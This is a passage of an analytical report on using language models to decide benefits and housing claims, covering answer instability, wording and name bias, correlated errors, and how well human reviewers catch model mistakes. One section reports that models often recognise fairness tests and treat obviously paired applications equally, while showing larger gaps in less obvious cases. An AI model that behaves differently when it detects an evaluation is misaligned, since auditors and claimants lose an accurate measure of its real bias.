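Judging a model's choices by outcomes still requires deciding what the housing is for, even though outcomes look more objective. Suppose family A has an 80% chance of becoming homeless again after a stay in a shelter and a 70% chance after transitional housing. For family B, the chances are 50% and 20%. Family A is more likely to become homeless again with either service, but transitional housing would lower family B's risk by 30 percentage points, three times as much as family A's. A model that chose family B would be right if the aim was to prevent homelessness, but wrong if it was to help the most vulnerable.

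If an agency does choose to decide by outcomes, a language model may not be the best tool. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a statistical model in New York that used 15 risk factors and would have identified people at risk of homelessness better than staff did. It also mentions research in which matching people to programmes by predicted outcome left some of them worse off, so it advises against fully automating such decisions.

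Reasoned agreement among experts is probably the best standard for judgements that no later event can confirm, such as whether the reluctant mediation counted as progress. Several caseworkers would read the same file and decide separately, then discuss it and decide again. Researchers could compare the model's answers with both sets of decisions and see whether it raised the considerations that changed people's minds. The first set would also supply the missing figure for how often experts agree without talking. If the caseworkers still disagreed about families A and B after a full discussion, the model's choice couldn't be scored as right or wrong, and the agency would have to decide what it wanted the housing to achieve.

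## Would deciding every case with one model make treatment more equal?

For 23% of the disability applicants whom Maestas and colleagues studied, the choice of first examiner determined whether they ever got benefits. Having one model decide every claim would remove that element of luck. But to treat applicants equally, the model would also have to give the same file the same answer each time and ignore legally irrelevant differences between files. Even then, it could make the same mistake about thousands of people.

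### Asking the same question twice

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 cases in which a US federal appeals court had split two to one. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case into five paragraphs that changed the names and gave the facts and each side's best arguments. They then asked three models to name the winner of each case, 20 times in identical words, with the temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are, at zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named each party the winner at least once in 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o in 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 50.4%.

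A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave each argument. A claimant who received one of them could not have known that another run might reach the opposite conclusion.

These figures exaggerate the problem for everyday claims, because the questions were ones that had divided judges, and a question counted as unstable if even one answer in 20 differed. Newer models can be much more consistent when the law clearly favors one outcome, as GPT-5 was across all 200 runs of the car accident case that Posner and Saran gave it. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models whether contracts supported particular statements, such as that the recipient of confidential information may copy it. When they sent an identical request 12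 times for each contract, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer every time for all 30 contracts, Claude Sonnet 5 for 29 and GPT-5.6 Terra for 24. When they varied the order of the answers and which other questions appeared in the request, the numbers fell to 27, 23 and 22.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the randomness from a model's output. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models repeatedly judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on one set of prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. One suspected cause is that servers process many people's requests together, which can change the order in which they add numbers and therefore the rounding. If so, the result of a very close claim could depend on which other requests the server was processing at the time.

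A model's verdicts can also depend on which company hosts it. In a test reported in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, received the same prompts through two hosting services, and its verdicts matched in only 217 of 279 cases. An agency that moved to a cheaper host might change some of its decisions without realizing it.

Reasons can vary more than yes-or-no answers. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model twice listed the legal issues in a set of tax judgments. Its two lists scored 78 out of 100 for agreement, while lists by two human experts scored 88.

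An agency could hide this inconsistency by running each file once and keeping the answer, but the result would still depend on chance for a worker whose file would have split 12 to 8 over 20 runs. It would be better to run each file several times and treat a split as a warning. On another 93 contracts, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all 12 times for 76 of them, and 70 of those answers (92%) were right. Zhang and colleagues' totals imply that its answers on the other 17 were right only about half the time. Files that split like these are the ones to send to a caseworker. Using the model's majority answer instead brought only small and uncertain gains.

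### Files that differ in ways that shouldn't matter

Two workers with the same pay cut will have different names and describe what happened in different words. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested how much the wording matters, using complaints Americans had made about banks and other financial firms. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, education, class and location, with instructions to keep every fact. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that gives each possible answer a probability, then decided whether the complainant should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

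Complaints whose style suggested an older, college-educated or richer writer got slightly better results. In the main test of 1,000 complaints, the rates at which different groups got money differed by no more than half a percentage point. In a larger pool of 3,000, the biggest gap was 0.84 points, between high-class and low-class styles judged by GPT-4o-mini. A gap of that size would come to 840 payments in every 100,000 complaints.

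Individuals faced a bigger risk than groups did. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 3.8% of the time from GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% from GPT-5-mini and about 3% from Jev. For GPT-5-mini, at least one of the 36 versions got a different decision from the others in 23% of complaints. The gaps between groups stayed small because these changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out, but a person could still lose money because of them.

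Some rewrites accidentally changed a fact. In a sample of them, Claude Opus 5.5 found a change that could matter in 3.3% and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. But when Priest left out every version that either model flagged, GPT-4o-mini's decisions still disagreed nearly as often. Changes in facts that ought to matter, such as a documented bank error, also affected the models' responses at least 49 times as strongly as the largest difference between groups of styles.

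For Jev, the writer's apparent background explained only about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint, while 47% came from which of the two models had rewritten it. So for claimants who have an AI tool polish their story, the choice of tool could matter more than their schooling. An agency could try to solve this by rewriting every claim in one plain style before deciding it. In Priest's test, this cut GPT-4o-mini's education and class gaps by around 90%. But it reversed two of Jev's gaps, favoring younger and less educated styles, and it did not make decisions on individual complaints clearly more stable.

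A decision-maker should be somewhat sensitive to how people put their case. Suttle and Lillis (2026) argue in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that the right to a hearing means little if the decision-maker can't be persuaded, but that the outcome shouldn't depend on the advocate's skill. A letter that explains why a pay cut broke a promise should count for more than one that only complains. But the rewritten complaints made the same points as the originals, so the rewording was not a good reason to treat them differently.

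Tests that change only a person's name have found much smaller effects than many people fear. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five recent models judge job applications, loan applications and emergency patients under names that signalled race and gender. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The advantage of being first on a list was about as large as any demographic effect they measured, so an agency that has a model rank households has reason to shuffle their order.

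But models often recognise such tests. When four applications differed only in a name, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked what the request was for, they usually answered that it was a test of fairness. In *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), 14 models divided $10,000 among people asking for help with rent, medical bills or education. Most models split the money equally when the requests were identical except for the names. When the stories differed too, which made the comparison less obvious, the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121.

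Blame had a far larger effect than race in the same experiment. On average, people whose trouble came from outside causes, such as a layoff, got $469 more than people whose own choices had caused it, who in turn got $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause such as drinking. Many people would divide charity this way, but drinking is irrelevant to a benefit that depends only on income, and claimants who tell the caseworker everything might be treated worse as a result.

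Names are also a weak signal of identity, and removing them leaves the other signals in place. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and other work in which the prose of anonymous résumés revealed the writer's identity. *Assessing Agentic Large Language Models in Multilingual National Bias* (2025) found less bias by nationality in English than in other languages, though the models it tested are now old. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that 34 open models gave somewhat poorer responses to less fluent English. That test covered help with writing tasks, so its results are more relevant to a model that advises claimants than to one that decides their claims.

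The agency's wording of a question can also change the answer. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalyses the 2,000 rephrasings of legal questions that Choi had used to show that models are unreliable. For two of the five disputes, GPT-4.1's verdict changed in at most 3% of the rephrasings, but for two others its verdicts were split almost evenly. As in the repeated runs, most of the instability was in particular hard cases.

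### When past decisions guide new ones

An agency that wants like cases treated alike might show the model similar past claims alongside each new one. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tried this with 65 borderline requests for refunds, repairs and similar help under nine public policies. In one, an Airbnb guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six runs. The researchers then showed it three weaker requests as past cases, including one from guests who had left the tap running. When these were marked as denied, DeepSeek approved the new request in none of six runs. When the same three were marked as approved, it approved the new request in all six runs.

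Across all the requests, changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. The effect was 28 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the largest models from their companies, showed no such effect. Telling DeepSeek that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

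The facts of past cases had the opposite effect. When the researchers left out the recorded decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing strong past cases than after seeing weak ones. Having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor inconvenience next to having no water. A worker with a 29% pay cut might therefore be less likely to get approval if the search happened to bring up a case with a 60% cut.

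An identical claim could then get a different answer a month later because the collection of past cases had changed. A wrong decision in that collection could also lead to more wrong decisions, which would join the collection.

### One mistake, many claimants

"Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that this can make decisions worse overall even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than what each decision-maker used before. Suppose two firms hire in turn from the same applicants. If both use the same ranking, the second firm hires the runner-up, when its own assessment might have found a good applicant whom the ranking had placed too low.

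Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, answer the common complaint that a shared algorithm shuts some people out of every job. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is fixed too, however firms choose whom to hire. A person whom one firm rejects may be the next firm's top choice among those left. But they accept that a shared algorithm would shut out more people if each firm hired everyone above a set score. Unemployment insurance is closer to that case, because everyone who qualifies should be paid and nobody else gains when the agency wrongly refuses a worker. So their reply applies to scarce housing in St. Louis but not to benefits that everyone who qualifies is entitled to.

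Using models from several companies would help less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

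When a claim can only be granted or denied, two models that both get it wrong give the same wrong answer, so it matters how often a second model errs on the same claims as the first. As a rough estimate, the agreement rates on Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal questions imply that when GPT-4o disagreed with the court, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did about 79% of the time. If the two models' errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been 47%. The court's majority isn't always right, and o1's summaries may have biased both models in the same direction, but a shared summary could also mislead two models in a benefits office.

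### What a second look is worth

A model that makes fewer errors than caseworkers can still leave more people wrongly denied after review if it repeats its errors. In an invented example, 100,000 eligible people apply for a benefit, and everyone who is denied asks for a review. Caseworkers wrongly deny 10% of them, or 10,000 people. A different caseworker then reviews each denial independently and repeats 10% of the errors, which leaves 1,000 people wrongly denied. A model wrongly denies only 4%, or 4,000 people, but it makes the same error each time it sees the same file, so all 4,000 are still without benefits after it reviews their cases.

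The example assumes that everyone who is denied asks for a review and that caseworkers' errors are independent. More generally, if a share *a* of the people wrongly denied ask for a review, and the review repeats the error in a share *r* of their cases, the number still wrongly denied is the number wrongly denied at first × (1 − *a* + *ar*).

| Share who ask for review | Caseworkers repeat 10% of errors | Caseworkers repeat 40% | Model repeats all | Model repeats two-thirds |
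|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,667 |
| 65% | 4,150 | 6,100 | 4,000 | 3,133 |
| 30% | 7,300 | 8,200 | 4,000 | 3,600 |

When fewer than two-thirds of people ask for a review, the caseworkers lose their advantage and the model leaves fewer eligible people without benefits. About 65% of the people whom disability examiners refused eventually reached a judge, which would put the two systems almost level.

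It is also generous to assume that two caseworkers make errors independently. They read the same guide and the same file, and if nobody has phoned the employer, both will miss what the employer would have said. If the second caseworker repeated 40% of the first one's errors, the model would do as well as the caseworkers even if everyone asked.

The example is too harsh on the model, because models don't repeat every error and claimants can send new evidence. In the contract test, the published totals imply that Claude Sonnet 5 would follow a wrong answer with another wrong answer at least two-thirds of the time. At a two-thirds rate, 2,667 people would still be denied after everyone had asked for a review. For that number to fall to 1,000, the model would have to repeat only a quarter of its errors.

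The example includes no ineligible applicants, which favors reviewers who approve many cases. A reviewer who approved nine out of ten denied applicants without opening their files would also leave only 1,000 wrongly denied. A fair comparison would count wrongful approvals too.

It also matters who is wrongly denied. Caseworkers' errors might be scattered over all kinds of people, while the model's 4,000 errors could fall mostly on people with two part-time jobs. Those people would almost certainly be refused, and applying again wouldn't help. Some philosophers think fairness requires giving people a chance, and Hedden and Raghavan take that view seriously for jobs. It is less persuasive for benefits, because an eligible worker is owed the money, not a chance of it. But a group that is refused every time has a stronger complaint than the same number of unlucky individuals, because the agency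 could have noticed the pattern.

### Finding the error and undoing it

The best argument for using one model is also that the agency could notice the pattern. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when every outcome comes from a single algorithm. If the 4,000 denials happened because the model treated a missing payslip from a second job as proof of unreported income, the agency could correct its instructions, rerun the files and pay everyone it had wrongly denied, including the people who never asked for a review, whom the caseworkers' system helps least. The 10,000 human errors might have thousands of different causes, so correcting one might not fix the others.

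Someone would have to find the error first. Experienced caseworkers could take a random sample of denials and decide each case from scratch, with time to phone employers and claimants. If one denial in ten were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain about ten errors. If a fault affected only one denial in 1,000, a sample of that size would miss it 90% of the time, and the agency would need to check about 3,000 denials for a 95% chance of finding at least one example.

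People would still have to establish the right answers for at least part of the sample, even if another model did the checking. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistakes.

The agency would also need to test the model on altered files. Priest recommends repeating identical requests and rewording them, so that an auditor can tell bias against a group from instability. Priest also recommends changing facts that should matter, to check that the model responds to them. The test files should look like ordinary claims, since models recognise obvious tests. Auditors can also make mistakes. Vohra and Ravikiran at one point seemed to find that rewording their instructions made models biased against Black applicants, until they noticed that the Black and white names had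 been attached to different applications.

To rerun a claim, the agency would need records of the model's version and host, its instructions and any past cases it was given. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system with its purpose, versions and test results, and that any update that in effect changes a rule should go through the legal process for changing rules. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard. Caputo expects auditing to cost less than checking decisions one by one, since one evaluation can cover many of them. But an evaluation goes out of date when the system changes, and Simpson and colleagues saw a model's results change within a month though its name and version stayed the same.

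The agency must also be willing to act on what it finds, and able to reopen closed claims that nobody has appealed. Robodebt's error was easy to find, but the department kept making it for years after people pointed it out.

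## Does review by a caseworker correct the model's mistakes?

An audit finds a model's errors after people have received their decisions. An agency could also have a caseworker check each decision before it goes out, as some laws require. This helps only if the caseworker notices the model's wrong answers and leaves its right ones alone. The best test of whether benefits caseworkers can do this comes from Los Angeles.

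### Forty-five questions about food assistance

For *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits that help people apply for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. They had about four years of experience on average. They advise clients on a dozen or more programmes and don't decide claims, so they usually know less about SNAP than government eligibility workers do.

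The researchers first created 770 multiple-choice questions about the mistakes that agencies make most often, according to federal records of SNAP errors. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and experts who had audited SNAP cases revised them and confirmed the answers. One question is about whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. An older client on disability or retirement benefits can, but a younger client without a disability can't.

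Each caseworker answered 45 questions between May and July 2025, and the researchers asked them not to use Google or other tools. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggested answer to each one. The researchers had produced these suggestions in advance with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, then picked the most helpful correct suggestion for each question and, for some questions, the most plausible wrong one. They showed each of the 94 caseworkers between 0 and 21 wrong suggestions, which set the chatbot's accuracy between 53% and 100%.

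The control group got 49% of the questions right, while random guessing would have got 20% to 25%. The table shows the other groups' results. The averages in the third column are calculated from the number of caseworkers at each level of accuracy.

| Range of chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Average chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | None | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57% |
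| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76% |

The best suggestions raised caseworkers' scores by 27 percentage points, with no extra time spent on the questions. But in every group, caseworkers would have scored higher on average by copying every suggestion. This gap widened as the chatbot improved, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau".

### Following wrong advice and ignoring right advice

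For 35 of the questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion from the chatbot. Those caseworkers got about a fifth of these questions right, compared with 38% for the control group. So they failed to correct most of the chatbot's mistakes, and some gave wrong answers to questions they would have got right by themselves.

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy the most on easy questions. The control group got 75% of these right, and a wrong suggestion cut that share by about two thirds. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because only four easy questions came with wrong suggestions and the researchers had chosen the most convincing errors they could find.

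On hard questions, caseworkers often ignored good advice. The control group got 22% right. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right got 65%, so they still missed about a third even though the correct answer was on the screen.

Anyone who can't tell good advice from bad will trust a chatbot too much in some cases and too little in others. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (the correlation was 0.04). They reported using about 70% of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference between their agreement with good chatbots and with bad ones.

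A rough calculation shows how far this explanation goes. Suppose a caseworker copies 56% of the suggestions, whether they are right or wrong, and answers the other questions unaided. With a 98% accurate chatbot, the caseworker would score (0.56 × 98%) + (0.44 × 49%), or 76%. The 56% comes from fitting that result, but it also predicts the other results fairly well:

| Situation | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
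|---|---|---|
| All questions, least accurate chatbots | 57% | 57% |
| All questions, middle group | 70% | 73% |
| Hard questions, chatbot always right | 66% | 65% |
| Easy questions, wrong suggestion | 33% | About a quarter |

Real caseworkers surely don't copy at random, but their average scores look much as they would if they did.

If this is right, telling caseworkers to trust the chatbot more would lead them to reject fewer correct suggestions but accept more wrong ones. A caseworker who copied 80% of the suggestions would score 88% with the best chatbots, but would get only 15% of the easy questions right when the suggestion was wrong. To make fewer mistakes of both kinds, caseworkers would have to get better at recognizing wrong suggestions. Experience seems to help little, since years on the job were only weakly related to accuracy.

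Eligibility workers would probably score higher than 49% without help, because they have more training and cover fewer programmes. But most of the control group knew the answers to the easy questions, and wrong advice still misled their colleagues, so greater knowledge might not protect an adjudicator. The caseworkers may also not have been paying close attention. About 37% failed a difficult mid-test attention check, although the results were similar among those who passed.

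Every question in the test also had a single right answer. A caseworker who doubts a suggestion about travel costs can look up the rule in a manual, but has to use their own judgment to decide whether a 29% pay cut is unreasonable. We can't tell from the experiment whether reviewers would give in more easily to a fluent argument on that kind of question or hold on to their own opinion more firmly.

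### When caseworkers have to ask for advice

In the experiment, a suggestion appeared with every question, whereas at work a caseworker has to remember that the chatbot exists and decide to ask it. Nava, the company whose chatbot inspired the experiment, tested use at work in a 14-week pilot at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Its chatbot answered from a fixed set of vetted sources and linked to them.

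Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of the 61 caseworkers used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use declined over time and was higher at offices that handle quick intakes than at those that work with clients for months. The keenest users were at sites where staff took an active part in the training, colleagues helped each other and the organisation kept encouraging its use. Nava estimates that the chatbot improves accuracy by 40% in relative terms, or about 20 percentage points for caseworkers who start at 49%.

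Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) lists reasons people didn't use the chatbot. Some checked clients' benefits only once or twice a month and forgot about it. Others worried that its rules were out of date, wanted local information that it lacked, or felt that they already knew the answer. The last reason matters most for accuracy, because a caseworker who is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to check it with the chatbot.

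When a model drafts every decision, the adjudicator doesn't have to remember to ask for a draft. But the adjudicator can still stop reading the drafts carefully, and a log of approvals wouldn't show whether that had happened.

### Child welfare workers who overruled a score

Older studies of child welfare are more encouraging. Since 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a statistical tool when deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. The tool uses county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For some time after the launch, a technical fault fed it incorrect data, so some scores on workers' screens were too high or too low.

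De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only around 30% of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the highest-scoring reports, which the tool flagged. They investigated 66% of the flagged reports, and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

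A worker who ignored the tool completely would also seem to correct its mistakes, but these workers took some notice of it. After the tool arrived, they investigated 71% of the highest-risk reports, up from 58%.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) studied racial disparities in the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. If the county had investigated every report with a score of 15 or more, it would have investigated 71% of the Black children and 51% of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. In the decisions workers actually made with the tool's help, the gap was 9 points. The research group GroupLens (2022), in an article with the same title, reports gaps of 18 and 7 points from an extended analysis.

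The workers, who mostly weren't trying to reduce the gap, thought the tool scored families too high for having had contact with public services. Therapy through a public programme shows up in the county's records, while private therapy doesn't. One worker described a family that the county had just investigated and found to be doing fine. When somebody anonymously repeated the same allegation, the tool still rated the family as high risk.

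A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that the workers made better decisions. The tool was better than the workers at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict, and a real difference in risk could justify part of the gap. The workers also considered things it didn't predict, such as whether a child was in danger that day. And people don't always make a tool's results fairer. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of bail hearings in which judges departed from an algorithm's recommendations in ways that increased racial disparities.

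### Newer evidence from child welfare

Grimon and Mills have since run a randomised trial to test whether this kind of help improves children's lives (*Better Together?*, 2025). They studied teams of about five social workers who met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could look at a score that predicted the risk of a child going into foster care. In the sample of 4,681, hospital admissions for children's injuries were 21% lower when teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated the same share of reports overall.

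The teams investigated more of the children at greater risk of harm, but not more of those with high scores, so following the score doesn't explain this result. Their discussion notes suggest that the tool, which summarised a family's history, led them to pay more attention to what had changed in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that decisions based on the score alone would have been worse, but they couldn't test this directly because letting the algorithm decide alone was neither legal nor practical.

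Other teams made much less use of a similar tool. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed discussions of 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, some of which came with a score, for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and explained away scores that disagreed with their own view. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision. Workers like these would be hard to mislead with a faulty score, but they would also disregard a correct warning.

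### Why an explanation can make errors harder to catch

Unlike the child welfare tools, which gave workers a number, a language model writes an argument. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that displaying the data behind the Allegheny tool's scores might have helped workers spot the fault, or might have led them to trust the display and stop checking the original records.

Gosciak and colleagues suggest adding word-for-word quotations from policy documents so that caseworkers can check the chatbot's answers. A study of doctors gives some idea of how that might work. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an answer and sources from a system running on Llama 4 Scout. The physicians judged whether each source supported the system's answer,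 and could then change their own.

Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Unlike the Los Angeles caseworkers, they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but their ability to do so depended heavily on the sources.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the system | No source seemed to support it |
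|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: adopted the right answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Physician right, system wrong: kept the right answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

The physicians nearly always rejected a wrong answer when the sources didn't support it, but most gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the wrong one. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign the sources, so the cases with convincing sources may have been harder in other ways. But the result is plausible for benefits law too. A model could accurately quote Colorado's rule on lost overtime in a case where an exception applies because the employer had guaranteed the overtime. A reviewer who checked the quotation against the statute would find it there, but would miss the error unless they also looked for the exception and for the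 guarantee in the file.

### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers need time to check a model's suggestions, but none of these studies varied how much time they had. The Los Angeles caseworkers took a median of about 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, so they can't have spent long checking the chatbot's reasoning. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure made people rely too much on automated advice.

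An agency that buys a model to save money will be tempted to shorten reviews. In a hypothetical agency, an adjudicator spends an hour on each claim and decides eight a day. If the agency expects 40 reviews a day, each gets 12 minutes, which is enough to read the model's reasons but not to wait for an employer to call back. If each review takes the full hour, the model saves no labour. The agency could reserve the full hour for claims on which the model's answers disagree and for its random audits.

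Advisers at Citizens Advice, a British charity, use a chatbot called Caddy. According to *Introducing Caddy*, an adviser sees an answer only after a supervisor has approved it, and otherwise gets the supervisor's comments. This means a more experienced person checks each answer, but the adviser has to wait. Stanford Law School reports that some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves, and that the team was considering allowing experienced staff to do so.

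The best-supported condition for catching a model's mistakes is independent access to the facts. Allegheny workers could read the report of the call and see the correct records even when the tool was using wrong ones. The teams in Grimon and Mills' trial also had information the algorithm lacked. In Los Angeles, caseworkers had only the question, the suggestion and their memory, which may explain much of their poor record at catching errors. A benefits reviewer would therefore need the original letters and the power to contact people, as well as the model's summary. In the Canadian case notes Moon and colleagues studied, for example, a model sometimes credited one parent with what the other had done, and nobody could discover that from the summary alone.

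Forming their own opinion first may also help reviewers. Allegheny workers made a recommendation before they ran the score. But the physicians also recorded their own answers first, and they still gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where the system was wrong. Forming an opinion first also takes nearly as long as deciding the claim without a model.

Reviewers can correct the model's mistakes only if they have the authority to depart from its answer. The Australian assessors could see that a funding level was wrong but couldn't raise it. Having to get permission doesn't always stop people, since Allegheny workers left about a third of the flagged reports uninvestigated even though this took a supervisor's approval. Grimon and Mills also estimate that forcing teams to investigate every high-scoring child would have made results worse. But authority alone isn't enough. The Los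 Angeles caseworkers were free to reject any suggestion and still followed many wrong ones, while the Douglas County workers used their freedom to dismiss scores they disagreed with.

A model could also make review easier by listing the facts it lacks, as the checklist system built by Afane and colleagues does. For the pay-cut claim, a reviewer who saw "no information on whether other workers took the cut" would know what to ask. This seems more useful than a general warning that the model may be wrong, which doesn't tell the reviewer where to look. Gosciak and colleagues note that evidence that such warnings work is limited, and that the warnings could also reduce trust in correct advice.

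None of these studies tested whether a list of missing facts helps reviewers catch more errors. In the trial by Magesh and colleagues, drafted questions made Colorado's adjudicators no better on average, so a list may not help either. It could even make some errors harder to find. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe pilots who fail to notice a problem because the cockpit system hasn't flagged it. Similarly, a reviewer might check the gaps on the list and miss one that the model left out, or fail to question a fact that the model wrongly marked as settled.

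### Measuring the reviewers

An agency could test whether its own reviewers catch errors by repeating the Los Angeles experiment on a small scale. It would mix old claims with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work, attach wrong draft decisions to some of these claims, and intercept the results before they reached anyone. The planted errors should be clear, such as a miscalculated wage or an overlooked letter of objection.

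The agency would have to count both the mistakes that reviewers fix and the correct decisions that they wrongly change. Suppose a model decides 900 of 1,000 claims correctly and reviewers fix a fifth of its 100 mistakes. That corrects 20 claims, but accuracy doesn't improve if they also wrongly change 20 of the 900 correct decisions, or 2.2%. On the 35 questions where the Los Angeles researchers could compare right and wrong suggestions, caseworkers who saw a right one still answered wrongly 27% of the time. Trained adjudicators with the whole file should do far better, but if they fixed only a fifth of the model's mistakes, they would have to wrongly change fewer than 2.2% of its correct decisions for review to improve accuracy.

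## What are agencies using these systems for, and what does the law let them decide?

By late 2026, several US states were using AI to look for mistakes in food assistance cases. Officials in those states said caseworkers still made the decisions. Some government software acts without a caseworker, but it is much simpler and handles only routine steps.

### Flags, drafts and decisions

Michigan's tool, MiCARA, checks SNAP cases for possible errors before the state approves them. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), a senior official told state senators in March that the tool had done 17,500 reviews in three months and had caught more than $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 reviews. Those numbers don't show how well it works, because the state hasn't disclosed how often it flags a correct case, as Blake's *SNAP Benefits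 Face an AI Shift* reports. The ACLU of Michigan has asked for records on the tool's mistakes, especially with complicated applications and people whose first language isn't English.

Nevada's system scores possible errors by risk so that staff can check the most likely ones first. Its maker, SAS, reported that it helped caseworkers find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months. West Virginia has bought the same system and expects it to be fully running by early 2027. Florida has set aside $4 million for similar technology, and WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) covers objections from members of Congress.

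Other states use bots, which are programs that follow fixed instructions. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo to state agencies, lists several bots, and the table compares some of them with the AI systems.

| System | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, MiCARA | Flags possible errors before approval | Eligibility worker |
| Nevada, SAS | Scores possible errors | Eligibility worker |
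| Georgia, renewal bot | Fills in the renewal and flags mismatches | Eligibility worker |
| Illinois and New Mexico, report bots | Process a household's periodic report if nothing has changed | No worker, unless the report is incomplete or shows a change |
| Texas, death-record bot | Sends a notice of adverse action to a one-person household if official records show a death | No worker before the notice goes out |

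The last two systems can act alone because their tasks need almost no judgement. None of the systems in the table decides whether something is "unreasonable" or whether someone had "good cause". But a family whose claim is flagged may still have to find another payslip or wait longer for money, even if a caseworker eventually approves the claim.

In unemployment insurance, New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini to simplify how people submit information when they start a claim, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*. Another state agency claimed that its system "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in a month. Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) cite this claim in *Evaluation as Due Process* as an example of hasty adoption and describe such state experiments as largely unexamined.

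Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used machine learning to flag requests for benefit advances that might be fraudulent, leaving staff to decide whether to pay. Its own analysis in 2024 found that the model flagged some groups, including certain age groups and nationalities, more than others. The Guardian reported in January 2025 that the department had also used AI to sort thousands of letters a day so that staff would see those from vulnerable people sooner. This second system comes closer to recognising hardship, but it affects only how soon someone reads the letter.

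### Who is too ill to work?

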